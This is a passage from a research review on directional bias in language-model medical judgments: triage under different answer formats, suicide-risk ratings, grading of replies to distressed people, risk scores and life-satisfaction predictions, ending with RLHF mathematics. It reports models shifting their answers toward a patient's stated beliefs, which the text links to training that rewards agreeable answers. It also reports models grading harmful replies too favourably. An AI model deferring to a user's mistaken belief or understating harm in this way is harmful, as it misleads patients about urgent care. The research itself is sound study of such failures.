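In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in two studies, with quite different results. The first, from March 2026, gave five models 17 cases, using some prompts that copied the exam-style instructions and others that were plain messages of the kind a patient might send. Two language models then converted the free-text replies to the four-level scale. The five models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompts and 70.1% with the plain messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by almost 15 percentage points with the plain messages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse.

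The largest effect came from a single asthma case in which only the answer format changed. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

This study had several weaknesses. Language models wrote the cases under a physician's direction, and the case of diabetic ketoacidosis was much more severe than the original one. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The plain messages also differed from the exam-style prompts in more than format. The original prompts gave mixed results. On the original asthma case with symptoms only, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7. Which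 model looked unsafe therefore depended on how the asthma attack was described. Removing the exam-style instructions from one of those versions made GPT-5.2's advice less urgent.

The second study used all 60 original cases and six models. A language model rewrote each case as a patient's message without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewritten messages.

| Case description | Answer | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
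|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's message | free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The last two rows use the same messages, so the difference between them comes from the answer format. Free text made under-triage more common, the opposite of what happened with the asthma case in the first study. The emergency figures again come from four written cases and two illnesses.

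Part of the increase comes from the scale. Every under-triaged free-text answer recommended care on the same day, but the scale has no level between "go to the emergency department now" and "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", so the judges scored these answers at the lower level. In addition, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient should check or report. Such advice may work well in a conversation, where the patient can reply, but a test with one message and one answer cannot show whether it does.

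Requiring a letter answer therefore does not explain missed emergencies in general, and the revised paper's title reflects this. The March title blamed evaluation format, "not model capability", and the new title says "not only". In the second study, models answering with a letter did slightly better on patients' messages than on the original prompts, so informal wording alone did not make them do worse. This is only limited evidence against the claim that real messages would be harder, because the messages kept every relevant fact, including laboratory results, and real patients often leave such facts out.

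ChatGPT Health's rate of missed emergencies in free text is unknown. On the plainest version of each of the 60 cases, it gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time, close to the six models' 81.8% with the same prompt. Four of those plain versions were emergencies, and it under-triaged one. The 52% under-triage rate comes from all 16 versions of each emergency, and the second study did not run most of them.

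### Tracing the format effect inside models

Requiring a model to answer with a letter might change how it represents the case, or only how it turns that representation into an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, using three small open models whose internal activity is accessible. Each model processed the 60 patients' messages twice, once with instructions to choose a letter at the end and once without. The format changed both the number of errors and their direction.

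| Model | Letter: too low / too high | Free text: too low / too high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 / 7 | 5 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 / 7 | 8 / 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 / 3 | 8 / 6 |

When the smallest model answered by letter, it was strongly biased toward reassurance, often choosing "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24–48 hours". This bias disappeared in free text. The researchers then reassigned the letters, so that A might mean the emergency department and D staying at home. Accuracy rose from 55% with the original arrangement to an average of 70% across the 23 others, close to the 72% in free text. Much of this model's bias therefore came from how the letters were originally assigned.

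The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. While the models processed the case, the classifiers distinguished the two kinds of case almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the model produced its answer letter, the AUCs were 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, near chance, for Qwen. The researchers also broke the activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. The medical features they had identified were active during the case but inactive just before the letter, when most of the active features responded to the answer instructions.

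These results suggest that the format matters mainly when the model selects an answer, but they do not establish the cause. The models process text from left to right and the letter instructions came last, so their activity while reading the case had to be nearly the same in both formats. The urgency signal was about as weak at the start of a free-text answer as before a letter, so its weakening cannot by itself explain why the formats gave different results. A model may recover the information about urgency as it writes a longer answer, which it cannot do when it has to give a letter immediately. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues switched off or adjusted features linked to the format in the smallest model, at most 2 of its 60 letter answers changed.

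### Conversation makes advice less urgent

In the largest comparison of formats, models consistently shifted toward reassurance in conversation. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 914 cases from five public collections, including chatbot conversations, Reddit posts and messages to doctors. Twenty emergency physicians labelled most of the cases, five to a case. Twelve models either chose one of four urgency levels or replied as they would in a chat, and GPT-4.1 judged the urgency of each chat reply. The main comparison used 527 cases with a single correct level.

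| Model | Too urgent: chosen level | Too urgent: conversation | Not urgent enough: chosen level | Not urgent enough: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 17.9% | 4.7% | 11.5% | 23.8% |

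In every model, over-triage was less common and under-triage more common in conversation than when the model chose an urgency level. Average accuracy was about 71% in both formats, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change. GPT-5.4 was right 77.2% of the time in both formats, but most of its errors overstated urgency when it chose a level, and most understated it in conversation. When the two formats gave different levels for the same case, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average.

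Conversation improved results for mild cases and worsened them for urgent ones, as a general downward shift in judged urgency would. Among ordinary users, who mostly have milder problems, the same shift would prevent more unnecessary visits and cause fewer missed emergencies than in these 527 cases, half of which were emergencies. In a typical failure, the reply first suggested calling the doctor or visiting an urgent care clinic and listed the signs of an emergency only later.

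The judge could have created this shift by rating long replies as milder than they were. To check, two of the researchers labelled 132 replies without seeing the judge's ratings. They agreed with the judge 75% and 84% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, and the judge's ratings were not lower than theirs on average. This shows that people using the same scoring rules get similar results to the judge, but patients may interpret the replies differently.

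The two formats also differed in what a model had to answer. A model choosing a level had to assess urgency. The conversational version added no question about urgency to the chatbot conversations and Reddit posts, which made up about four fifths of the 527 cases, so a model could concentrate on whatever else the person had asked. This makes the comparison a less precise test of answer format, but closer to how people use chatbots.

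Given these findings, the upward bias of 0.47 levels in the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues may overstate how alarming the chatbots' advice would be in an ordinary conversation, because the test required them to choose a level.

### Reassuring friends and patients with a theory

People often mention someone else's opinion when they describe their symptoms. Half of the prompts in the ChatGPT Health test included such a remark, for example "My friend said it's nothing serious". Anchoring, the influence of an initial suggestion on a later judgment, appeared in borderline cases, for which physicians accepted two adjacent levels of urgency. In these cases, 32 of 240 recommendations differed from the one for the plainest version of the case when the prompt included a remark, compared with 8 of 240 when it didn't.

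The reported odds ratio for this change is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It comes from a statistical model that gives each case its own baseline rate. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* links the figure to friends and family minimising symptoms. But the remarks included both false reassurance and false alarm, and the odds ratio covers changes in either direction. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent.

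In cases with a single correct answer at one of the two most urgent levels, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.9% without a remark and 13.4% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that other people's opinions matter little when the clinical signs are strong. The test shows that remarks can change ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, but it is weak evidence that they make the advice less urgent overall.

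When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same prompts on Claude Opus 4.6, the remarks had a clearer directional effect. For the ketoacidosis patient described by symptoms only, Claude recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a remark and in one of the eight with a remark. For the asthma patient, the number fell from five to two. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version of both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such remarks would mislead Claude, but they show that a remark that reverses one model's advice may have no effect on another's.

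Patients may also argue for their own diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang, in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), simulated this with 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o-mini played the patient over three rounds of conversation, and the tested model then chose among four answers. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and emphasised whatever supported it, but still mentioned the facts that did not fit.

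All six models became less accurate. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. The patient's belief matched 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, the lowest share of any model. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. That benchmark is somewhat too low because the researchers gave the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which a model might have chosen anyway, so the drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than these matches.

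Lowering the temperature did not prevent the decline, and it made two weaker models' results worse. This would be expected if the patient's belief shifts a model's most likely answer, because less randomness then makes the model repeat the same mistake more consistently.

Some of the loss in accuracy occurred before the final diagnosis. When o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, held the conversations itself, the patient's belief lowered its accuracy only from 87.2% to 85.1%. When it diagnosed patients from GPT-4o's conversations, its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 72.8%. The patient's belief had probably already influenced GPT-4o's questions and replies.

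All these models are old, and the simulated patients were unusually persistent, so current models may resist better. The study also measured diagnosis, and the effect on urgency would depend on what the patient believed. Someone who insists that chest pain is indigestion pushes a model toward reassurance, while someone who insists that a headache is a tumour pushes it toward alarm. (Training that rewards agreeable answers could strengthen both effects.)

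### Conditional bias

A conditional bias is a directional bias that appears under a particular condition, such as when the prompt includes a reassuring remark or the model must answer with a letter. When an evaluator pools prompts with and without the condition, some of this bias adds to the variance and looks like noise.

Let b(z) be the average signed error when cue z is present. The error identity from the first section then becomes

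mean squared error = (average of b(z))² + variance of b(z) + average variance within each cue

Suppose a system rates patients, on average, half a level too low when they quote a reassuring friend and half a level too high when they quote a worried one. Among patients who quote the same kind of friend, its errors have a variance of 0.10.

| Share with a reassuring friend | Directional bias | Variance between cues | Variance within cues | Mean squared error |
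|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 80% | −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 100% | −0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the system looks unbiased but noisy, yet an evaluator who knows what the friend said can predict the direction of the error. Asking the same question many times would not remove the 0.25, because the cue stays the same on every run. A test that records only whether a remark was present, and not its direction, would also find an average effect of zero. This may have happened to some extent in the ChatGPT Health test, where changes in each direction were almost equally common.

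The other rows show that the same system's overall bias depends on the mix of users. Across all three rows, it ranges from zero to half a level toward reassurance. If people mostly consult a chatbot after a friend has told them not to worry, a test with equal numbers of reassuring and alarming remarks will miss the bias they encounter.

Differences in answer format also add to the variation in results across many studies. For a product that always replies in conversation, the effect of that format is part of its bias, like the level error of a single model. The effect also varies between models, so an evaluator cannot measure it on one model and subtract it from another's results. To account for this, the crossed statistical model described earlier would need an extra term for each combination of AI model and format.

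### Testing a product as people use it

To find out what causes a bias, an evaluator should change only one feature of the prompt. Rewording a case without changing the clinical facts is hard. In the second study of answer formats, the physician who checked the 60 rewritten cases rejected eight, four of them because the new wording made the problem sound less urgent. Without this check, some of the effect of softer wording would have looked like an effect of the format.

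The crossed design described earlier separates the effect of wording from differences between runs. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024) used a version of it with a single model. Five disaster physicians developed nine prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 391 simulated patients, for 35,190 answers. To detect conditional bias, an evaluator using this design should also report the average signed error for each prompt.

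Estimating the bias of a deployed product requires a different design. The evaluator should test the product with its usual instructions, tools and settings, let it reply in its normal format, and answer any questions it asks. The messages should vary as real ones do, with missing facts, reassuring and alarming remarks, and patients who have already settled on a diagnosis. The evaluator can then weight the bias under each condition by how often that condition occurs among users. Ramaswamy and colleagues could not have done this weighting because they had no data on how people use ChatGPT Health.

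When scoring replies, a judge should record the main recommendation separately from any conditions attached to it, and the scale should include a level for same-day care. In the audit of the second study, a physician reviewed 15 difficult replies and, for each one, agreed with at least one of the two automated judges about what it recommended. But the level of care the physician thought was right fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6 of the 15. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the reference labels, and a better automated judge would not have resolved it.

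## Bias in suicide-risk ratings, harm grading, risk scores and predictions of well-being

Language models are biased toward alarm in triage, but not in every judgment about harm. They have overstated suicide risk in some tests and understated it in others. They are usually too lenient when they grade replies to people in distress. Their predictions of life satisfaction vary too little between countries, so the predictions are compressed rather than shifted in one direction.

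A rating or a probability should depend less than a triage recommendation on which mistake the rater considers worse. But a rating on a labelled scale does not fully isolate the rater's estimate, because it also depends on where the rater sets the boundaries of labels such as "high risk".

### Suicide risk

In an early test, ChatGPT rated a patient as less likely to attempt suicide than professionals did. *Beyond human expertise* (Elyoseph and Levkovich, 2023) gave the free version four descriptions of Jane, a 37-year-old who was losing her job and whose boyfriend had just left her. The descriptions differed in whether she felt like a burden to others and whether she had close friends. ChatGPT rated each description three times on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of 379 people trained in mental health professions. The table shows the ratings averaged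 across the four descriptions.

| Rating of Jane | Professionals | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress and mental pain | 5.85 | 6.08 | +0.23 |
| Likelihood of suicidal thoughts | 4.56 | 4.33 | −0.23 |
| Likelihood of a suicide attempt | 3.10 | 1.80 | −1.30 |
| Resilience | 4.31 | 3.25 | −1.06 |

In all four descriptions of Jane, ChatGPT rated a suicide attempt as less likely than the professionals did, by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Its other ratings were not consistently more reassuring. It rated Jane as about a point less resilient than the professionals did, and its rating for suicidal thoughts was about a point below theirs in one description but slightly above in another. The comparison cannot show who was right, because Jane is invented and the professionals may have overstated her risk.

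More recent GPT models slightly overstated risk in a different task. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) had five clinicians and five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, rate 125 AI-written journal entries for signs of suicidal thinking (*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*).

| | No risk | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' consensus | 55 | 20 | 31 | 19 |
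| Models' consensus | 31 | 40 | 34 | 20 |

On a scale of 0 to 3, the models rated entries 0.23 levels higher than the clinicians did on average. Nearly all of the difference comes from entries that the models called low risk and the clinicians called no risk. Because no risk is the lowest level, errors on these entries can only be upward, so random mistakes could explain part of the difference. The difference had little effect on the decision to intervene, which both groups reserved for moderate and high risk. The models' consensus missed about 3 of the 50 entries that called for intervention and wrongly flagged about 7 of the other 75.

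GPT-3.5 Turbo raised false alarms on 53% of the entries that needed no intervention. The free version of ChatGPT that underrated Jane's risk in March 2023 also ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so newer models cannot be the only reason for the change from underrating to overrating. Holley and colleagues told their models to act as clinicians experienced in crisis response, and asked about suicidal thinking rather than the likelihood of an attempt. Either difference could have raised the ratings.

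Evidence from real conversations suggests that AI understates suicide risk, although it comes from one older open model. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph et al., 2025) used 100 chat histories from a German crisis service for young people. Four psychologists and the model, Mixtral-8x7B, judged whether each of 16 risk factors was present, and a weighted sum of these judgments gave one of four risk levels. The study reports how often the model identified each level correctly, and readers can work out the direction of its errors from these rates.

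When the model received only the questions, it recognised 5% of the high-risk cases and 6% of the very-high-risk ones, and it rated 51% of the cases that were above low risk as low risk. When it also received examples of how to answer, it recognised 48% of the high-risk cases and 31% of the very-high-risk ones, but it overrated half of the low-risk cases. The examples largely replaced a strong downward bias with errors toward the middle of the scale.

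The system's design may have produced much of the original bias. A missed risk factor always lowers the sum, so a model that overlooks information will underrate risk even if it has no tendency to reassure. The model answered each question from up to five short excerpts, while half of the people at very high risk had sent at least 370 messages, so it could easily have missed a message that mentioned a plan. With only the questions and the lowest randomness setting, the model's repeated ratings agreed perfectly on which cases were high and very high risk, so its failure to recognise most of the people at those levels was bias, not run-to-run noise.

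Model ratings can also be compared with the person's own judgment. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, wrote case descriptions from the survey answers of 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave the same severity level as the person in 78–88% of cases. Agreement was lowest for suicidality and self-harm. These percentages do not show whether the other ratings were too high or too low.

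All the models in these suicide-risk studies are at least two years old. The psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues is better evidence about recent chatbots, which were biased toward alarm in that test.

### Replies to people in distress

Models that grade replies to suicidal people tend to understate how harmful the replies are. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the RAND think tank, used a standard training test for mental health workers. The test gives two possible clinician replies to each of 24 remarks by a suicidal patient, such as one that nobody cares whether the patient lives or dies. Experts had rated all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

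| | Average difference from experts | Average absolute difference | Correlation with experts | Spread of ratings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | +0.86 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 2.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.73 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.73 |

The absolute differences are the models' published total scores divided by 48. A positive difference here means that the model rated the reply too favourably and so understated its harm.

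The errors of ChatGPT and Claude look mostly like a shift. Both models ranked the replies in almost the same order as the experts, but ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 higher than the experts did. The two models' ratings were slightly more spread out than the experts' (standard deviation 2.22), which rules out compression. Gemini's ratings covered a narrower range, were more scattered, and were less consistent when the researchers repeated the test, with a correlation between repeats of 0.73, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for the other two.

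A lenient model can still agree with experts more closely than many people do. The test's total score adds up the distances from the experts' ratings, so lower is better. Claude scored 36.7, compared with 41.0 for master's-level counsellors after training in an earlier study. McBain and colleagues had expected the models' ratings to differ from the experts', but were surprised that they consistently differed in the same direction.

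A larger study shows why an evaluator should report bias and unreliability separately. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 mental health conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The researchers excluded each model's ratings of replies from its own family. To measure consistency, they tested whether a model and the experts agreed on which systems wrote better replies, even if one gave higher scores overall.

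| Quality | Experts' average | Models' bias | Consistency | Share of squared error due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.7 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 7–39% |
| Empathy | 4.0 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 30–48% |
| Helpfulness | 3.9 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 19–41% |
| Safety | 4.7 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 3–12% |

The last column applies the error identity from the first section to the published figures to show what share of the mean squared error is squared bias. The rest is variance, some of which comes from the experts' own inconsistency. The models rated helpfulness roughly half a point too high but broadly agreed with the experts about which systems were more helpful. Their safety ratings had little bias, but the models often disagreed with the experts about which systems were safer. Badawi and colleagues conclude that correcting the average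 would not make the safety ratings reliable.

The bias on safety was small partly because the experts' average was already 4.7 out of 5, so the models' average could be less than 0.3 points higher. For three of the four models, the bias was 73–88% of the maximum possible, compared with 42–68% for all four models on helpfulness. The poor consistency is partly explained by the narrow range of the experts' average safety scores for the nine AI systems, from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little difference for a judge to detect. A test of safety grading would need many more replies that experts consider unsafe.

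Across seven qualities and four models, 26 of the 28 average differences were positive. Language models wrote most of the replies, so a preference for a familiar style might explain part of this pattern. It cannot explain all of it, because the replies in McBain and colleagues' test came from a training instrument published in the 1990s.

### Harm scores from a panel of models

Models can also differ widely in how severely they grade the same answers. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five open models scored 2,849 AI-written answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, from 0 to 1. The strictest, Gemma 3 27B, gave an average score of 0.158, and the most lenient, Ministral 14B, gave 0.072. The differences were larger for particular kinds of harm. The study reports these as multiples of the panel's average, and the table converts them into points.

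| Model | Kind of harm | Panel average | Multiple of panel average | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | privacy | 0.011 | 2.33 | +0.015 |
| Gemma 3 27B | social, such as stereotyping | 0.043 | 2.08 | +0.046 |
| OLMo 32B | social | 0.043 | 0.30 | −0.030 |
| Nemotron 30B | factual errors and missing information | 0.168 | 1.39 | +0.066 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | factual errors and missing information | 0.168 | 0.40 | −0.101 |

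Privacy harm scores differ by the largest multiple but the smallest absolute amount, because the panel found almost no privacy harm. The disagreement about factual errors matters much more. Nemotron's average score for them was about 0.23 and Qwen's was about 0.07.

As with the psychiatric chatbots, these differences are noise across the panel but bias for anyone who relies on one model. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median score, so one strict or lenient model has little influence. A hospital that used only Qwen would get factual-error scores that average about 0.10 lower than the panel's.

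The study had no human reference labels, so the extent of the panel's own bias is unknown. All five models may be too lenient, as the judges of mental health replies were. Ministral also wrote the answers it was grading, which could explain its low scores.

A model's strictness can depend on the kind of harm. Qwen was lenient about factual errors but scored psychological and economic harm about 1.5 times as high as the panel did, so subtracting one constant from all its scores would not align them with the other models' scores. The strictest and most lenient models overall had the most strongly correlated scores of any pair, but their correlation was only 0.53, so the panel also had a good deal of pattern noise.

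### A badly chosen target

A risk score that uses no language model and has no statistical error can still be biased because it predicts the wrong thing. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) summarises the best-known case, from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. A widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their healthcare would cost. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and white patients, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker, because spending did not reflect need equally in the two groups.

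Suppose two equally sized groups of patients each need 10 units of care, but one group receives 10 and the other only 7 because care is harder for them to reach. A perfect predictor of cost gives scores of 10 and 7. It predicts cost without error, but it understates the second group's need by 3 units and the average need across both groups by 1.5. More data would not correct this, because the model would still be predicting cost instead of need.

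A second problem arises when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. For example, a child welfare agency may want to predict a child's risk of harm if the agency does nothing. Suppose that the risk for one type of family is 40% without help, and that the agency investigated half of these families and its services reduced the risk for that half to 20%. The recorded rate of harm is then 30%, and a model that learns this rate perfectly will understate the risk of doing nothing by 10 points. It will also rank these families below a type with a 35% risk that services do not reduce, even though these families are at higher risk without help and would benefit more from it.

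Training on outcomes recorded after successful treatment makes a model's risk estimates too low. As described earlier, comparing an accurate estimate with such outcomes makes it look too high. One remedy is to train only on cases in which nobody intervened, but this works only if the data include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. If staff left some families alone because of reassuring signs that nobody recorded, the estimate will still be too low.

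Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for this problem when they write code for a risk score. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description and sample data. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method for estimating the outcome without intervention.

| Models and instructions | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
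| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, told how the decision affects outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, told the same | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could solve the problem but often did not unless prompted. In 57% of the unguided child welfare responses, they mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes and then wrote code that ignored this effect. Most of these responses warned the user that the predictions did not estimate what the risk would be without intervention. The high employment figure may partly reflect memory, because economists have often used that dataset to study the effects of programmes.

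The researchers judged the code without running it, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown. In the healthcare data, only 0.9% of patients had entered the programme, so the bias would hardly change the average estimate, although it could be larger for the kinds of patient who usually enrol. Users may also do little to check the choice of target. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

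### Language models as risk scores

A language model can also produce the risk score itself, without any training on the outcome. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on US Census Bureau data. In the main task, each model read ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. This requires the same skill as scoring the risk of harm, because people with the same recorded facts have different outcomes and a good score must reflect that uncertainty.

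The researchers obtained scores in two ways. In the first, the model chose between answers A and B, and the score was the probability it gave to the high-income answer, averaged over both answer orders. In the second, the model wrote a probability as a number. They measured calibration by grouping people with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's score and its actual rate of high income.

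| | Discrimination (AUC) | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chosen answer | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, written probability | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-trained), chosen answer | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-trained), written probability | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people | 0.79 | 0.03 |

With chosen answers, Gemma ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but its scores were about 60 percentage points too high on average because it gave nearly everyone a high probability of a high income when only about 37% had one. Few of the other models erred this far in one direction. Base models' scores mostly clustered around 50%, which resembles compression, while instruction-trained models' scores were often too close to 0% or 100%.

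The calibration gap ignores the sign of each error, so it would not reveal these differences by itself. To find the direction, an evaluator also has to compare the average score with the overall rate.

Some models were also biased between racial groups. With multiple-choice prompts, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. The gap was 0.13 for Yi 34B. These were the two worst cases, and some base models instead gave Black people higher scores than Asian people.

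Newer work on reoffending deals more with noise and discrimination than with directional bias. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Models with about the same overall accuracy can disagree about the same prisoner, which is pattern noise. The study considers a "lowest-risk policy" for such cases. This kind of policy would protect prisoners from an arbitrary high score but introduce some downward bias, because taking the lowest of several noisy estimates lowers the average estimate. The choice of what to predict matters here too, because people can return to prison without committing a new crime.

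*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added no predictive power to the information already recorded about each defendant. That information, including criminal history, predicted reoffending poorly in this dataset, so the model had little useful information on which to base its predictions. Neither study shows whether language models generally overstate or understate the risk of reoffending.

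### Life satisfaction

The clearest error in models' predictions of life satisfaction is that the predictions vary too little between countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B against answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries to the World Values Survey. Each model received a person's country, income, health, employment and other characteristics and predicted that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The models' predictions missed the person's own answer by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression trained on the survey.

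All the models made their largest errors for the least satisfied people. The regression did too, so this pattern alone is not evidence of bias. A few facts about a person cannot explain every extreme answer, so good predictions should vary less than the answers do.

The comparison between countries avoids this problem because it uses averages over many people. After adjustment for individual characteristics, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. They underestimated satisfaction in Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia. They overestimated it in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya, and so understated how badly life was going in some of the least satisfied countries.

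The models understated the effects of income and of feeling free to make one's own choices, but exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction. They may therefore predict too little satisfaction for an unemployed person in a rich country and too much for an employed person in Ethiopia. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models rely on ideas common in their training text, which comes largely from rich countries and often stresses the harm of losing a job.

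Part of the error seems to come from missing or unused knowledge. When the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its predictions for the four African countries moved part of the way toward the survey answers. Its predictions for countries the added text did not mention also changed.

### Where the direction agrees across tasks

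The direction of bias is most consistent when models grade replies. Seven model judges across two studies, which used different experts and scales, rated replies too favourably on nearly every measure. The direction varies more when models assess people. Recent chatbots overstated psychiatric urgency and GPT models slightly overstated the risk in journal entries, but an older model missed most of the high-risk cases in real crisis chats. When models predict life satisfaction, the direction depends on the country and the kind of misfortune.

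A model may therefore overstate the danger to a patient and also understate the harm in a reply to that patient. GPT-4o was among the models whose consensus overrated the risk in the journal entries, and it was the most lenient of the three in the RAND-led study. The two studies used different material, so they do not prove that the same model has both biases under the same conditions. But a developer who uses a language model to check a chatbot's replies for safety should not assume that a model that is cautious when rating patients will also grade replies strictly.

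## How preference training and caution training can shift judgments

Training can make a model's advice more alarming or more reassuring, depending on which answers it rewards. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggested that rewards for caution might explain why chatbots overstate psychiatric urgency, but they tested only finished products. The mathematics of preference training shows how this could happen. Comparisons of models before and after training show that related tendencies change, but most of these comparisons concern money, moral dilemmas or general knowledge.

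### How RLHF turns ratings into behaviour

RLHF has three steps. First, people compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. For the man with the tight chest, they might compare "call an ambulance now" with "see your doctor this week".

Second, the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. The standard method assumes that

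Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))])

If people prefer the ambulance reply in 82% of comparisons, the reward model should score it about 1.5 points higher.

Third, the developer trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Maximising the score alone can produce odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

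average reward − b × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref gives the starting model's probability for each answer and π gives the trained model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (To see why, rewrite the objective as b × ln Z(x) − b × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.) Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. A small b allows large changes.

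### A constant reward for caution

Suppose that the model can say either "emergency" or "not an emergency", and that the cautious answer earns D more reward. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for the other cancels Z(x). Taking logarithms then gives

new log-odds of "emergency" = old log-odds + D/b

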